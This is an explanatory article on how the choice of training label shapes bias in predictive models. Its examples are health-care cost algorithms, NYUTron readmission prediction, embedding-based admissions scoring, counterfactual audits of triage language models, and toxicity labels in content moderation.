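Cost was an understandable choice because insurers measure it precisely, sicker patients usually cost more, and one aim of the programme was to save money. The rest of the industry also used cost. When the Society of Actuaries compared ten widely used tools, it judged them by how well they predicted costs. Optum replied that the researchers had confirmed its model was "highly predictive of cost, which is what it was designed to do", according to NBC News' *Racial bias found in widely used health care algorithm*. Optum also called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", according to another news report archived by the AI Incident Database.

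The tool's stated goal was to find patients with complex health needs, and cost is a poor label for that. Optum's reply would be a good defence if the tool were meant to forecast budgets.

A payer that only wants to save money would do better to predict avoidable costs rather than total costs, because care management works mainly by preventing medical crises and tends to increase spending on primary care and help at home. The model trained on avoidable costs identified 21.5% of them, compared with 18.7% for the model trained on total costs, and its top group had about 50% more Black patients. On this evidence, predicting avoidable costs could have made the programme both fairer and better at saving money.

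A later trial gives another reason to doubt that expensive patients are the right ones to enrol. *Care Coordination for High-Need, High-Cost Commercially Insured Patients* (Duru, Harwood and colleagues, 2025) followed 93,379 people whom an insurer had selected because they were in the top 5% of spending and likely to stay there. The insurer randomly chose which of them its nurses would phone to offer care coordination. Over the next year, the offer did not reduce emergency visits, hospital admissions or total costs. Only 26% of the people assigned to the offer took part, and the help was fairly light, so the programme may have been too weak to help anyone, and the trial cannot separate that explanation from poor selection.

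### What the manufacturer and others changed

Optum repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients and confirmed the result. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. Optum and the researchers then tried a label that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the inputs or the training process. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

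Obermeyer and colleagues hoped to include such improvements in a future version of the product, but their paper and Optum's public statements at the time do not establish that hospitals ever received that version. New York's financial and health regulators told UnitedHealth to show that the tool was not discriminatory or stop using it, according to FOX 5 NY's *NY investigating UnitedHealth over use of allegedly racially biased algorithm*.

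The actuarial firm Milliman (2020), which sells risk scores, tested two models that rely on diagnoses and found no indication of racial bias under the definition Obermeyer and colleagues had used. The result is plausible because diagnoses follow illness more closely than past spending does. But Milliman was testing its own product, and a model that relies on diagnoses can still give low scores to sick people whom no doctor has diagnosed.

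Replacing the label is not always possible. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, uses predicted spending to adjust its payments to health plans, so its models have to predict some form of spending. Stanford HAI's *Increasing Fairness in Medicare Payment Algorithms* describes a way to keep spending as the label but correct its values. The researchers measured disparities in spending between racial and ethnic groups, set fairer spending targets, and developed two algorithms to meet them.

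### NYUTron and the readmission label

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines*, applied the encoder approach to a whole hospital system, NYU Langone Health in New York. Their model, NYUTron, has 109 million parameters and the same basic design as the smaller BERT. They pretrained it on the fill-in-the-blank task for three weeks, using 7.25 million clinical notes (4.1 billion words). They then fine-tuned separate versions for five tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital and denied insurance claims.

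The team studied readmission most closely. Their dataset had 506,740 discharge notes, and a note counted as positive if the patient had a new admission note within 30 days of leaving. Software could assign these labels from the records without a physician reading the notes. Eric Oermann, one of the project's leaders, said in NYU Langone's *Creating Foundational AI Models for the Health System* that the team focused on readmission "mainly due to the historical significance", since people had long tried to predict it.

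NYUTron predicted this label well. On notes written after its training period, it had an AUC of about 0.80, roughly five points above a model that used four standard risk factors. In a small test on 20 discharge notes, it identified 9 of the 11 patients who were readmitted, while the median physician identified about half. Its false alarm rate was the same as the physicians' median.

From January to April 2022, the team ran NYUTron on live discharge notes as physicians signed them. Patients returned within 30 days after 3,271 of the 29,286 discharges. NYUTron flagged 2,692 of these cases, a sensitivity of 82.3%, and its precision was 20.6%. Its AUC was 0.787, slightly lower than in earlier tests.

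The precision implies that NYUTron flagged about 13,100 patients, or 45% of everyone who went home. The share is this high because the team chose a low threshold, 0.07, to catch more than 80% of readmissions. No hospital can give special attention to nearly half of its discharged patients, so staff would have to start with the highest scores. The trial measured how well the model predicted readmission in daily use. It had no intervention or comparison group, so it could not measure whether the predictions helped anyone.

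### What physicians found in 100 correct predictions

After the trial, physicians reviewed 100 readmissions that NYUTron had correctly predicted and found that 39 were planned. Of the 61 unplanned ones, 50 would have led to a financial penalty under federal rules, and the physicians judged 27 of those 50 preventable.

Some of the 27 were important. Three of the patients had *Clostridioides difficile*, a contagious bowel infection that is often deadly in older people. But in most of the 100 cases, a warning at discharge would not have prevented the return. For instance, a patient who goes home between rounds of chemotherapy is supposed to come back. Predicting that readmission is useless, even though it is easy because the discharge note sometimes gives the date.

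The scores make this worse because they averaged 82.1% for planned readmissions and 31.9% for unplanned ones. A nurse who started at the top of the list would therefore see many patients who already had appointments before reaching those who might need help. If the hospital raised the threshold from 0.07 to 0.5 to save the nurse's time, it would tend to drop unplanned readmissions and keep planned ones. Planned readmissions can also inflate the AUC because they are easy to rank above patients who stayed home.

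The review has serious limits, starting with how the team chose the cases. The paper's results section describes six physicians and 100 randomly sampled cases. But its methods section describes ten physicians and 100 cases made up of the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring from each of the five largest departments. The methods section is more detailed, and its account better fits the very wide spread of scores in the review.

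If the methods section is right, the 27% is not an estimate for all of NYUTron's correct predictions, and the gap between the two average scores is probably larger than it would be in a random sample. Even so, if the low-scoring cases were all just above the threshold, the averages imply that roughly 33 of the 50 highest-scoring readmissions were planned, compared with about 6 of the 50 lowest-scoring ones.

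The reviewers also knew that each patient had come back, and hindsight can make a readmission seem more preventable than it was. They came from internal medicine and neurosurgery but judged paediatric and obstetric cases too. They saw only correct predictions, so they could not tell how many preventable readmissions NYUTron had missed. If the 27% figure held for the whole trial, about one flagged patient in 18 would have had a preventable readmission.

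Jiang and colleagues wrote that the real test would be randomised trials of interventions based on the predictions. NVIDIA, which collaborated on NYUTron, reported that the model had scored more than 50,000 discharges and emailed the results to physicians, and that the team was planning such a trial. According to the American Hospital Association's *Telling the Hospital Story*, NYU's doctors and executives use the model.

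The group's next major paper, *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), presents Lang1, a family of text-generating models fine-tuned for the same five tasks, but does not report a trial of this kind. The one-billion-parameter version had a slightly higher average AUC than NYUTron, and a single model could handle all the tasks. The readmission label still counts returns for any reason. The paper calls its task labels an "objective" ground truth. The readmission label is objective in the sense that two people checking the records would agree on whether a patient came back, but they might disagree on whether anyone could have prevented the return.

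### How to compare labels before training

A developer can test a label before training a model by checking whom a perfect model would select. For example, a hospital allocating places in a care programme can rank last year's patients by the label's actual value and mark the point where places would run out. If the wrong patients are above that cutoff, the label is at fault, and no model trained on it will fix the problem.

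For the cost label, this exercise would have put some White patients above the line and sicker Black patients below it. Physicians could have checked the readmission label by reading a random sample of past readmissions and counting how many were planned or preventable. NYU's physicians did a similar review only after the model's live trial.

The exercise requires another measure of need to compare with the label, preferably one with different weaknesses. Blood pressure and blood sugar are useful because they do not depend on what an insurer paid. However, they are available only for patients who have been tested, so a hospital should also check who is missing from the data.

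The next step is often a repair that takes little work. For example, a readmission label can leave out planned returns. *Modern Perspectives on 30-Day Hospital Readmission Reviews* reports that Lenox Hill Hospital in New York excluded scheduled procedures and chemotherapy when it reviewed its own readmissions. Software can separate planned from unplanned returns fairly reliably. In *A probabilistic approach to enhance the efficiency of case finding*, an algorithm flagged readmissions as unplanned, and reviewers who checked a sample of 271 agreed with 94.1% of the flags. A hospital could relabel hundreds of thousands of old notes this way without asking physicians to read them.

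A readmission label also needs to account for death. Under NYUTron's definition, a patient who goes home and dies a week later counts as not readmitted, the same as a patient who recovers. *ClinicRealm* (2024), which compares language models with older methods on clinical predictions, avoids this by using a label that covers both unplanned readmission and death within 30 days.

A label for preventable readmissions would be closer to what a hospital wants, but physicians would have to assign it case by case. They might not need to label many cases. When predicting readmission, NYUTron reached an AUC of around 0.75 with 10,000 labelled notes, and using nearly 400,000 raised it only to about 0.80. Preventability is probably harder to predict, so a smaller set of better labels may not work as well, but this result is a reason to try it.

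If several labels pass these checks, the developer can train a quick model on each one and test every model on every outcome, as Obermeyer and colleagues did. The results show what the organisation gives up by choosing one label over another. They should include who gets selected, because that is where the three models in that study differed most. Lenders could run the same comparison. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that credit scores predict outcomes related to income, and therefore reflect inequalities in jobs and pay. A lender might find that a model trained to predict one missed payment selects quite different borrowers from a model trained to predict an eventual loss.

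### Predicting who would benefit

*Evaluating treatment benefit predictors using observational data* notes that choosing patients by risk assumes that those at the highest risk will also benefit the most. Where that assumption fails, as it does for the patient awaiting a transplant, the alternative is to predict the benefit, which is the patient's risk without the programme minus their risk with it.

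Suppose a nurse's help would cut one patient's risk of readmission from 60% to 58%, and another's from 30% to 18%. A model that ranks patients by risk would put the first patient ahead. But helping 100 patients like the first would prevent about 2 readmissions, and helping 100 like the second would prevent about 12.

Nobody observes the same patient both with and without the programme, so a hospital has to estimate the programme's effect by comparing similar patients who did and did not take part. At Kaiser Permanente, a large American health system, Marafino, Schuler and colleagues (2020) projected from past data that choosing patients by predicted benefit instead of risk would reduce the number of patients treated per readmission prevented from 33 to 23.

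Kaiser later tested the idea on patients whom a risk model would have passed over. Marafino, Plimier and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 9,959 of these low-risk patients to the programme or to usual care. The readmission rate was 7.7% with the programme and 8.2% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

Sheth, Anders and colleagues (2026) report a much larger effect in *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*. They studied 9,266 high-risk patients in Washington State who had Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes. One group of clinics kept ranking patients by risk, while another switched to ranking them by predicted benefit. The switch was associated with 92 fewer emergency visits and hospital admissions per 1,000 patients per month. The staff who contacted patients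 did not know which method had produced their lists.

However, the study did not assign clinics at random, and several of its authors work for Waymark, the company that ran the programme and earns money when hospital use falls. The size of the effect is also a little hard to explain. Staff engaged 31% of the patients, and in that group the difference was 208 visits per 1,000 per month. Averaged over all patients, that accounts for only about 64 of the 92. The estimates are uncertain enough that the gap could be noise, but some other difference between the clinics may have contributed.

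A hospital with more eligible patients than places could get better evidence by assigning places by lottery among patients with similar scores and comparing the results. It would still have to choose which outcome to measure. Sheth and colleagues used emergency visits and admissions, which are easy to count but, like costs, depend partly on who can get to a hospital. If a programme helps someone who had been too ill or isolated to seek care, their visits may go up, and a model trained on visits would count the help as a failure.

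## How embeddings carry biased labels into scores

When past labels favour one group, a model can reproduce the favouritism only if its inputs help it tell the groups apart. The care-management tool that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race, but past costs carried some of the same information. Text usually carries much more, such as a "she" in a reference letter or a mention of a husband in a nurse's note. A pretrained model turns all of this into numbers, so a classifier can use gender, race or class even though nobody entered them as variables.

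Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, measured how much of the bias in labels reaches the scores this way. They studied university admissions, but their basic system, like many of the classifiers described above, used a simple statistical model on top of frozen text embeddings.

### Adding a known bias to real applications

Label bias, a gap between label and target that differs between groups, is hard to measure because researchers seldom have the correct labels for comparison. Isley and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the bias themselves. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, which admissions officers had scored from 4 to 20, and treated those scores as the truth. They then raised each man's score and lowered each woman's by a random amount that averaged b points, and trained models on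 the altered scores. When b is 1, the altered scores give men an unearned advantage of 2 points on average.

An OpenAI embedding model turned each applicant's résumé, essays, recommendation letters and transcripts into embeddings. The researchers kept the first 250 numbers of each embedding and added some structured data, but left out gender and other demographic details. A ridge regression, a linear model that discourages large weights, then predicted the altered score from about 1,000 numbers.

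They measured gender bias in the predictions with a correspondence experiment, a social science method in which researchers send decision-makers applications that are identical except for a sign of group membership. In one such experiment, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan found that employers called back applicants with names such as Lakisha and Jamal less often than applicants with identical résumés and names such as Emily and Greg.

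Isley and colleagues used language models to make a male and a female version of every application. The two versions differed in pronouns, titles, family terms such as "son", and gendered jobs and clubs. Each version also had the name of a past applicant of the matching gender from the same country. They measured the model's bias as the average score of the male versions minus the average score of the female versions.

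### From biased labels to biased scores

Let μ be the score that a model trained on the true labels would predict from an embedding, and let π be the probability that the applicant is a man, given the embedding.

1. A model trained on the altered labels predicts the true score plus the average alteration for applicants with that embedding.
2. The alteration averages +b for men and −b for women. For a given embedding it therefore averages bπ − b(1 − π), which equals b(2π − 1).
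3. The prediction is μ + b(2π − 1).
4. Changing an application from its female version to its male version changes the prediction by the change in μ plus 2b times the change in π.

Averaging over all applications gives

bias = baseline bias + 2b × (average π for male versions − average π for female versions).

The baseline bias is the gap that would appear even with the true labels. The difference in brackets measures how strongly the embedding reveals gender. It is 0 if the two versions look equally likely to come from a man, and 1 if the embedding always reveals the gender.

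In the admissions data, this difference was 0.912 and the baseline was −0.67, which favours women. With b = 1, the bias is −0.67 + 2 × 0.912, or about 1.15 points in favour of men, which is large given that most applicants score between 10 and 17.

The baseline can also hide bias in the training labels. At b = 0.37 the two terms roughly cancel, so a correspondence experiment would show almost no bias in a model whose training labels gave men an unearned 0.74 points.

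The measured bias matched the formula almost perfectly as the researchers varied b from 0 to 2.5. They also simulated admitting the top 20% of applicants by predicted score. The share of women admitted fell steeply as b rose, to nearly zero at 2.5. The average true score of the admitted class also fell, because less qualified men replaced better qualified women.

The derivation assumes that the alteration depends only on the applicant's gender. Real evaluators may be less consistent. If they marked women down only in technical subjects, for example, the simple formula would no longer be exact. Isley and colleagues still expect the main point to hold, since a model needs some trace of gender to reproduce a bias against women.

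### A gap without biased labels

A model trained on the true scores favoured women by 0.67 points, probably because the embeddings missed something that admissions officers value and that is more common among women. For example, if women did more public service and the embeddings captured it poorly, signs of being a woman would help predict the score. Models with a broader set of features had virtually no baseline bias, which suggests that the officers were not biased against men.

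For a linear model, the bias is the dot product of the model's weights and the average change in the embedding when the gender changes. A gap in scores can therefore appear whenever switching gender moves the embedding in a direction that the model uses.

Amazon's experimental hiring algorithm penalised résumés containing words like "women's". Isley and colleagues point out that this could have resulted from missing information about applicants as well as from biased hiring decisions in the training data, the usual explanation. A correspondence experiment cannot distinguish the two causes, which matters because better labels would fix only the second.

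### Taking gender out

Models could predict an applicant's gender from the embeddings with an AUC of 99.6%. One remedy is to remove the gender information through orthogonalisation, which finds the directions in which men's and women's embeddings differ and deletes them. If this works perfectly, the resulting embeddings contain no information about gender, and any admission rule that uses only those embeddings will admit men and women at the same rate.

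Equal selection rates are a mistake if one group is better qualified. Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for 200 places, and 120 of the best 200 applicants are women. A rule whose decisions are statistically independent of gender will admit about 100 women, so at least about 20 of those 120 will be rejected. The same would happen in a clinic if one group really did send more urgent messages. Isley and colleagues rejected orthogonalisation for this reason and did not test it on the applications. They add that orthogonalisation might count as illegal gender balancing in admissions.

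One tested remedy is redaction, which removes signs of gender from the text before the embedding model processes it. For example, "he" and "she" become "they", and a placeholder replaces the name. The male and female versions of an application are then identical, so they get the same score. But models could still predict applicants' actual gender from the redacted text with an AUC of 81.2%, presumably from subtler differences in what applicants wrote and what others wrote about them.

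Redaction therefore guarantees a perfect result in the correspondence experiment, but not fair scores. The experiment changes only the signs of gender that redaction removes, and the model can still use the remaining signs to reproduce the bias in its labels.

Another remedy is to score both versions of each application and average the scores. This also makes the measured bias zero, and it generally worked better than redaction. But it removes the baseline bias along with the bias from the labels. Because the baseline partly stood in for real qualifications that the embedding had missed, averaging took away points that women deserved. The resulting class had substantially fewer women, and was much less well prepared academically, than the class chosen by the method Isley and colleagues recommend.

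### Scoring only what is relevant

The researchers worked with the admissions staff to turn what the staff wanted to know about applicants into a rubric of 396 measures, with 335 for academic record, 39 for recommendation letters, 14 for essays and 8 for work history. One measure might be the applicant's grade in microeconomics and another the strength of a referee's endorsement. The system used generative models, OpenAI's GPT-5 models, only to score every application on every measure. A regression then predicted the admission score from those results.

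The rubric contained no explicit measure of gender, and the correspondence experiment found almost no bias at any value of b. Of the methods tested, using the rubric also produced the most gender-balanced classes and the highest true scores.

Models that used the embeddings predicted the altered labels more accurately than the rubric model did, but the rubric model was best at predicting the true scores. Much of the extra information in the embeddings was useful only for predicting the bias. An ordinary developer has only the biased labels to test against, and so would have picked a model that used the embeddings.

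Isley and colleagues describe three limits. A good rubric takes a lot of time and expert knowledge. Even a good rubric can leave some bias in place, because biased labels still affect how much weight each measure gets. For example, if evaluators undervalue women, and women do more public service, the model may learn to give public service too little weight. Leaving out group membership can also be a mistake in medicine, where membership sometimes helps predict risk.

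The test also favoured rubrics. The "true" scores came from admissions officers at the programme whose staff helped write the rubric, so the rubric covered most of what determined those scores. A clinic might find it harder to list everything that makes a message urgent. Restricting a model to relevant information could still work quite well in credit and triage, where experts already use written criteria.

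### Race in clinical notes

Clinical notes pose a similar problem. In *Write It Like You See It*, Adam, Yang and colleagues (2022) removed explicit mentions of race from nursing notes at hospitals in Boston and New York, and trained models to predict whether each patient was Black or White. The best model reached an AUC of 0.83 in Boston and 0.78 in New York. Forty-two physicians who were given ten of the Boston notes were right only 54% of the time and usually said they were guessing.

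Some of the clues were medical, such as sickle cell disease, which is more common in Black patients. Others reflected how nurses wrote. Mentions of bruising or redness predicted that a patient was White, perhaps because nurses more often missed these signs on darker skin. In Boston, nurses more often described Black patients as "very difficult". SciBERT, an encoder pretrained on scientific papers, changed its prediction for one patient from Black to White when the researchers added that the patient's family was "loving and caring".

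Removing the 25 most predictive words for each race lowered the Boston AUC only to 0.73. The best model combined two methods that used only word counts, so none of this required a sophisticated encoder.

Adam and colleagues then simulated a biased treatment decision. They took equal numbers of Black and White patients and randomly assigned half of them a condition that called for treatment. In the simulated records, eligible Black patients received the treatment less often than eligible White patients. A simple word-count model trained on those records also recommended it less often for Black patients. A 10-percentage-point gap in the training data led to a 3-point gap in the recommendations, and a 30-point gap led to a gap of almost 10 points. The model passed on only about a third of the bias, probably because race is much harder to predict from the notes than gender was from the admissions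 embeddings.

Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, found a similar pattern in seven tabular and medical-image datasets. Leaving members of a disadvantaged group out of the training data did less harm than researchers commonly assume. Biased labels did much more harm when other inputs revealed who belonged to the group. The study did not test language models, but the admissions formula would predict this result because it multiplies the bias in the labels by how well the inputs reveal the group.

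### Does the bias come from pretraining or from the labels?

Pretrained models also bring associations of their own. An encoder trained on web text may associate surgeons with "he" before it has seen any labelled examples. The bias transfer hypothesis holds that such associations carry over into the classifiers built on the encoder. If that is true, the encoder's developers could prevent a lot of harm by removing the associations once.

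In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) tested it on RoBERTa, an encoder similar to BERT. They fine-tuned it to identify people's occupations from online biographies and to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Before fine-tuning, they weakened the model's associations by removing gender directions from its embeddings, adding random noise, or discarding the pretraining.

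These changes made little difference to the biases of the finished classifiers. Even after the debiasing step, the classifier was 1.3 times as likely to identify surgeons correctly if their biographies had originally used "he" rather than "she". The fine-tuning data explained much more of the bias. When the share of "she" biographies in an occupation was 10% higher, the classifier's success rate for women relative to men was 6.5% higher. A drop in the pretrained model's bias as large as the one debiasing produced for nurses was associated with a change of only 0.5% in that relative rate.

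Pretraining still mattered because it made bias harder to remove by changing the fine-tuning data. Neither balancing the number of men and women in each occupation nor deleting every comment that mentioned a given identity from the toxicity data removed the bias. After the deletion, the classifier still rated the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because of how people had used it in the pretraining text. Deleting the comments did work for a model without pretraining, but that model was far less accurate.

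*Downstream bias mitigation is all you need* (2024) reached much the same conclusions on similar tasks. Other settings give different results. *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?* (2022), which mainly studied image models, found that pretrained biases could survive fine-tuning on data that did not contain them. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that biases also carry over when developers adapt a text generator with a prompt. This is less surprising, because a prompt leaves the model's weights unchanged.

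In a newer test that is closer to lending, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (*Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, 2025) asked three families of text generators, Llama, Gemma and Phi, questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" Before retraining, Llama gave the stereotyped answer an average probability of 78%, where 50% would be balanced. The researchers then retrained the models to give men and women similar probabilities, which lowered Llama's average to 53%.

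The researchers then wrote each person's record out as text and used the models as classifiers on three datasets about credit risk, employment and income. In one version, they froze the model and fed its embeddings to a small classifier. In the other, they fine-tuned the model itself. They compared men and women on overall accuracy, error rates and the share who got a positive prediction.

Debiasing reduced the disparity in 24 of 27 comparisons with frozen models and in 23 of 27 with fine-tuned ones. Many of the improvements were tiny. For example, when frozen Llama predicted who earned more than $50,000, the gap between men and women fell from 30.2 to 29.9 percentage points. On the credit data, fine-tuned Llama was worse on two of the three measures after debiasing, and the gap in favourable predictions grew from 5.0 to 11.8 points. That dataset is small, so the result may be partly noise.

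On this evidence, debiasing a pretrained model is worth trying but does not replace better labels. It also addresses a different problem from the one in the admissions study. An embedding without stereotypes can still reveal a person's gender, which is enough for a classifier to learn gender bias from biased labels. The income records that Arzaghi and colleagues used even stated each person's sex.

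### Encoders trained on clinical notes

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, looked for such associations in ClinicalBERT, a clinical encoder. Huang and colleagues built a different model with the same name, but both started from BERT and continued training on notes from the same Boston hospital. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, varied the patient's race and gender, and recorded the probability the model assigned to words such as "agreed" and "refused" for filling a blank.

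The model was less likely to predict "requested", "agreed" or "declined" for Black patients than for White men in the same sentences. Of 32 statistically significant differences, 21 were in the opposite direction from the word frequencies in the hospital's notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in Black patients' notes as in White patients' notes, yet the model assigned it a lower probability for Black women than for White men.

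The evidence does not establish Soetan's conclusion that the model mostly generated these biases itself instead of inheriting them from its training data. BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia before any hospital notes, and the audit did not check those texts. If the directions were random, about 16 of the 32 would contradict the notes by chance, which is not far below the 21 that did. The audit also did not test a classifier, so it cannot show whether any patient would get a different score.

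In *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025), an encoder that used clinical notes was more accurate than a model that used structured records, and its disparities between groups were smaller, by 56% on one measure and 26% on another. Notes may include details about a patient's illness that billing codes leave out. However, disparity measures like these usually compare predictions with recorded outcomes, so they can miss bias in the records.

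Developers can also try to make an encoder ignore demographic details. *FairEnc* (2026), a paper on glaucoma detection, uses a text generator to remove patients' demographic details from clinical notes or replace them at random, then trains the encoder on the rewritten notes. This may stop the encoder from relying on explicit mentions of race or sex, but the results from redacted applications and nursing notes suggest that subtler clues would remain.

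### Changing the patient in triage text

Most recent audits of triage models test generative systems. They usually adapt the correspondence experiment by changing a detail about the patient, keeping the symptoms the same, and checking whether the urgency level changes. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), for instance, gives the same abdominal pain and vital signs to a woman named Keisha, a man named DeShawn, and a patient whose name and gender are not stated. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) creates twelve versions of each case by combining two sexes with six racial categories.

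*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested ten generative models on 352 children's emergency visits. The models assigned each visit one of five urgency levels, first from the clinical description alone and then with one added phrase about race, language, housing or another circumstance. The prompt included an instruction to ignore such information.

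The results varied widely, and neither larger models nor medical ones were reliably more stable. Added phrases changed the urgency level in 41% of cases for one of the larger medical models, MedGemma-27B-IT, and in 16% for Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller general model. After the researchers fine-tuned Qwen on triage levels assigned by nurses, its rate fell to 5%. The fine-tuned model chose among the five levels by scoring each one, so it worked much like an ordinary classifier.

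The table shows how often some of the phrases changed Qwen's answer:

| Added phrase | Original: less urgent | Original: more urgent | Fine-tuned: less urgent | Fine-tuned: more urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 8.8% | 7.1% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Non-Hispanic Black | 10.5% | 8.5% | 2.6% | 1.7% |
| English-speaking | 14.2% | 4.8% | 4.5% | 1.7% |
| Needs an interpreter | 8.8% | 17.1% | 3.7% | 1.7% |
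| Stable housing | 18.2% | 0.6% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| Unstable housing or homeless | 2.6% | 15.6% | 1.4% | 2.8% |

Calling the patient White changed the original model's answer in 16% of cases, and calling the patient Black changed it in 19%. Most of these changes therefore have little to do with a preference for one race, and may just show that extra text easily changes the model's answers. Testing for group bias requires comparing matching phrases with each other. By that test, housing had a large effect on the original model and race had a small one.

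A model could also get a low rate of change by ignoring everything added to the description, so Aljohani and colleagues tested the fine-tuned model by adding real emergencies. It raised the urgency level in every case when told that the child was having a seizure, and in 93% of cases when told of severe breathing difficulty. It also remained stable on 245 triage examples from outside the hospital, although its training had included 245 similar examples, and the two sets may overlap.

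Some details affect racial groups differently without mentioning race. In *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables*, Zhang (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini rated patients as more urgent if they had come by ambulance. In the hospital data, White patients were more likely than equally urgent Black patients to arrive that way, so this tendency could favour White patients. The study is small, and some of its phrases may have carried medical information, such as one describing a patient who reached the hospital within ten minutes of the first symptoms.

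Unlike classifiers that return only a score, generative models can also introduce bias in their explanations. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) notes that a model may give the same answer for two patients but add an unfounded remark about one patient's lifestyle or tolerance for pain, which could influence the clinician who reads it.

Researchers can also use a model's inherited bias to study the people who supplied its labels. *Auditing Sex/Gender Disparities in Emergency Triage with LLM-based Paired Comparisons* (2025) trains a model and compares its output on pairs of cases that differ only in the patient's gender. The admissions study suggests interpreting such comparisons cautiously, because a model trained on fair labels can still produce a gap if it lacks relevant information.

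A small gap between versions of a note does not prove that the labels are fair. The fine-tuned Qwen model learned from nurses' decisions, and earlier studies have found that triage levels differ by race, language and insurance. If the nurses rated patients in some groups as less urgent than they were, the model could have learned to do the same from the wording of the notes. Adding "Black" or "uninsured" to the end of a note would not reveal this, because the original wording stays the same in every version. A hospital could look for this bias by checking whether, among patients the model rated equally urgent, one group later turned out to be sicker, using evidence such as laboratory results that does not depend on the triage nurse's judgement.

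## Content moderation, where the label is a disputed judgement

A moderation classifier learns to predict people's opinions about which comments are toxic, so its scores depend on whose opinions the developers collected and how they combined them. A platform that doubts its labels has no equivalent of the blood test a hospital can use to check a triage nurse's judgement. It can ask more people, but they may disagree for the same reasons as the first group.

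### From opinions to a toxicity score

The best-documented example is Perspective API, a free service from Google subsidiary Jigsaw that scores text for toxicity. Jigsaw defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to make people leave a discussion. Several annotators judge each comment. One public dataset in Jigsaw's *Research* contains 100,000 Wikipedia comments, and ten people judged whether each was a personal attack.

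If seven of ten annotators call a comment toxic, the developers can record the average, 0.7, or take a majority vote and record 1. They then train a model to predict the recorded number from the comment's text.

A score's public definition can differ from the one annotators used. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) point out in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* that Jigsaw's public definition requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could apply the label if either was true.

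Researchers can test whether a comment drives people away, because that is a question about behaviour. Hartmann and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues removed toxic content from people's social media feeds, and those people then spent less time on the feeds. Scrolling through a feed is different from staying in a discussion, but the result suggests that toxic posts hold some readers' attention even if they repel others.

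### What a majority vote leaves out

Suppose ten people annotate forum comments. Two belong to a community whose members joke with each other using a slur that outsiders once used against them. The other eight are outsiders.

| Comment | Outsiders who call it toxic | Insiders who call it toxic | Average | Majority label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A threat | 8 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | Toxic |
| A friendly joke that uses the slur | 7 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 0.7 | Toxic |
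| A coded insult to the community | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 0.3 | Not toxic |

The majority labels go against the insiders on both disputed comments. A classifier that reproduces those labels will remove the joke and leave the insult up, with 100% test accuracy. Recruiting a thousand annotators in the same proportions would not help, because the disagreement is not random. Keeping the averages preserves a little more information, since the joke's 0.7 indicates that it is less clear-cut than the threat. But an ambiguous comment that divided both groups could also average 0.7, so we can't tell from the average who disagreed.

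Cost was a bad label for the care-management programme, but Obermeyer and colleagues had a better measure of need. They could count chronic conditions, compare the results with laboratory tests, and train a new model. Nobody can count toxicity this way, so the platform has to decide whose judgement should prevail when people disagree, and defend that decision.

A majority vote treats disagreements caused by misunderstanding the same way as disagreements about what a forum should allow. If an outsider misreads a joke as an attack, the speaker can explain what it meant. But two people who both understand a bitter political insult may still disagree about whether it belongs on the forum, and no further fact will settle the matter.

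According to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), Sap and colleagues (2022) found that annotators who expressed more racist beliefs tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Jigsaw's researchers found that annotators' identities affected their ratings of comments about identity. In another study, many ratings changed when annotators could see the previous comment, but giving classifiers the same context did not improve their performance.

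### False alarms on identities and dialects

In 2018, Dixon and colleagues reported that Jigsaw's early models gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". This kind of mistake can happen even if every training label is correct.

Suppose 10% of 100,000 training comments are toxic, and 500 contain the word "gay". If 300 of those 500 are attacks, the odds that a comment is toxic are 1 to 9 overall but 3 to 2 when the word appears. A classifier that counts words learns that "gay" multiplies the odds by 13.5, so it gives a score of 0.6 to a sentence in which every other word is neutral. The score is this high because the data contained too few ordinary comments by and about gay people, not because the annotators made mistakes.

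Dixon and colleagues proposed measuring this bias with artificial sentences that differ only in the identity term, the same idea as the correspondence experiment in admissions. Jigsaw made the problem public, released about two million comments labelled for toxicity and mentions of identity, and ran a public competition to reduce the bias. Few commercial providers have been as open. But changing the training data does not always remove the bias, as Steed and colleagues found with their toxicity classifier.

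The labels were part of the cause of dialect bias. Sap and colleagues (2019) found that signs of African American English correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets. Models trained on those datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet as offensive if it was in African American English or its writer identified as African American. Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five Twitter datasets and found bias in the same direction in all five.

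The same pattern in five datasets, together with the later findings about annotators' beliefs, makes bias a much better explanation for the higher rate of flags than chance or content alone. The higher rate does not prove bias on its own, because two sets of tweets can differ in content as well as dialect.

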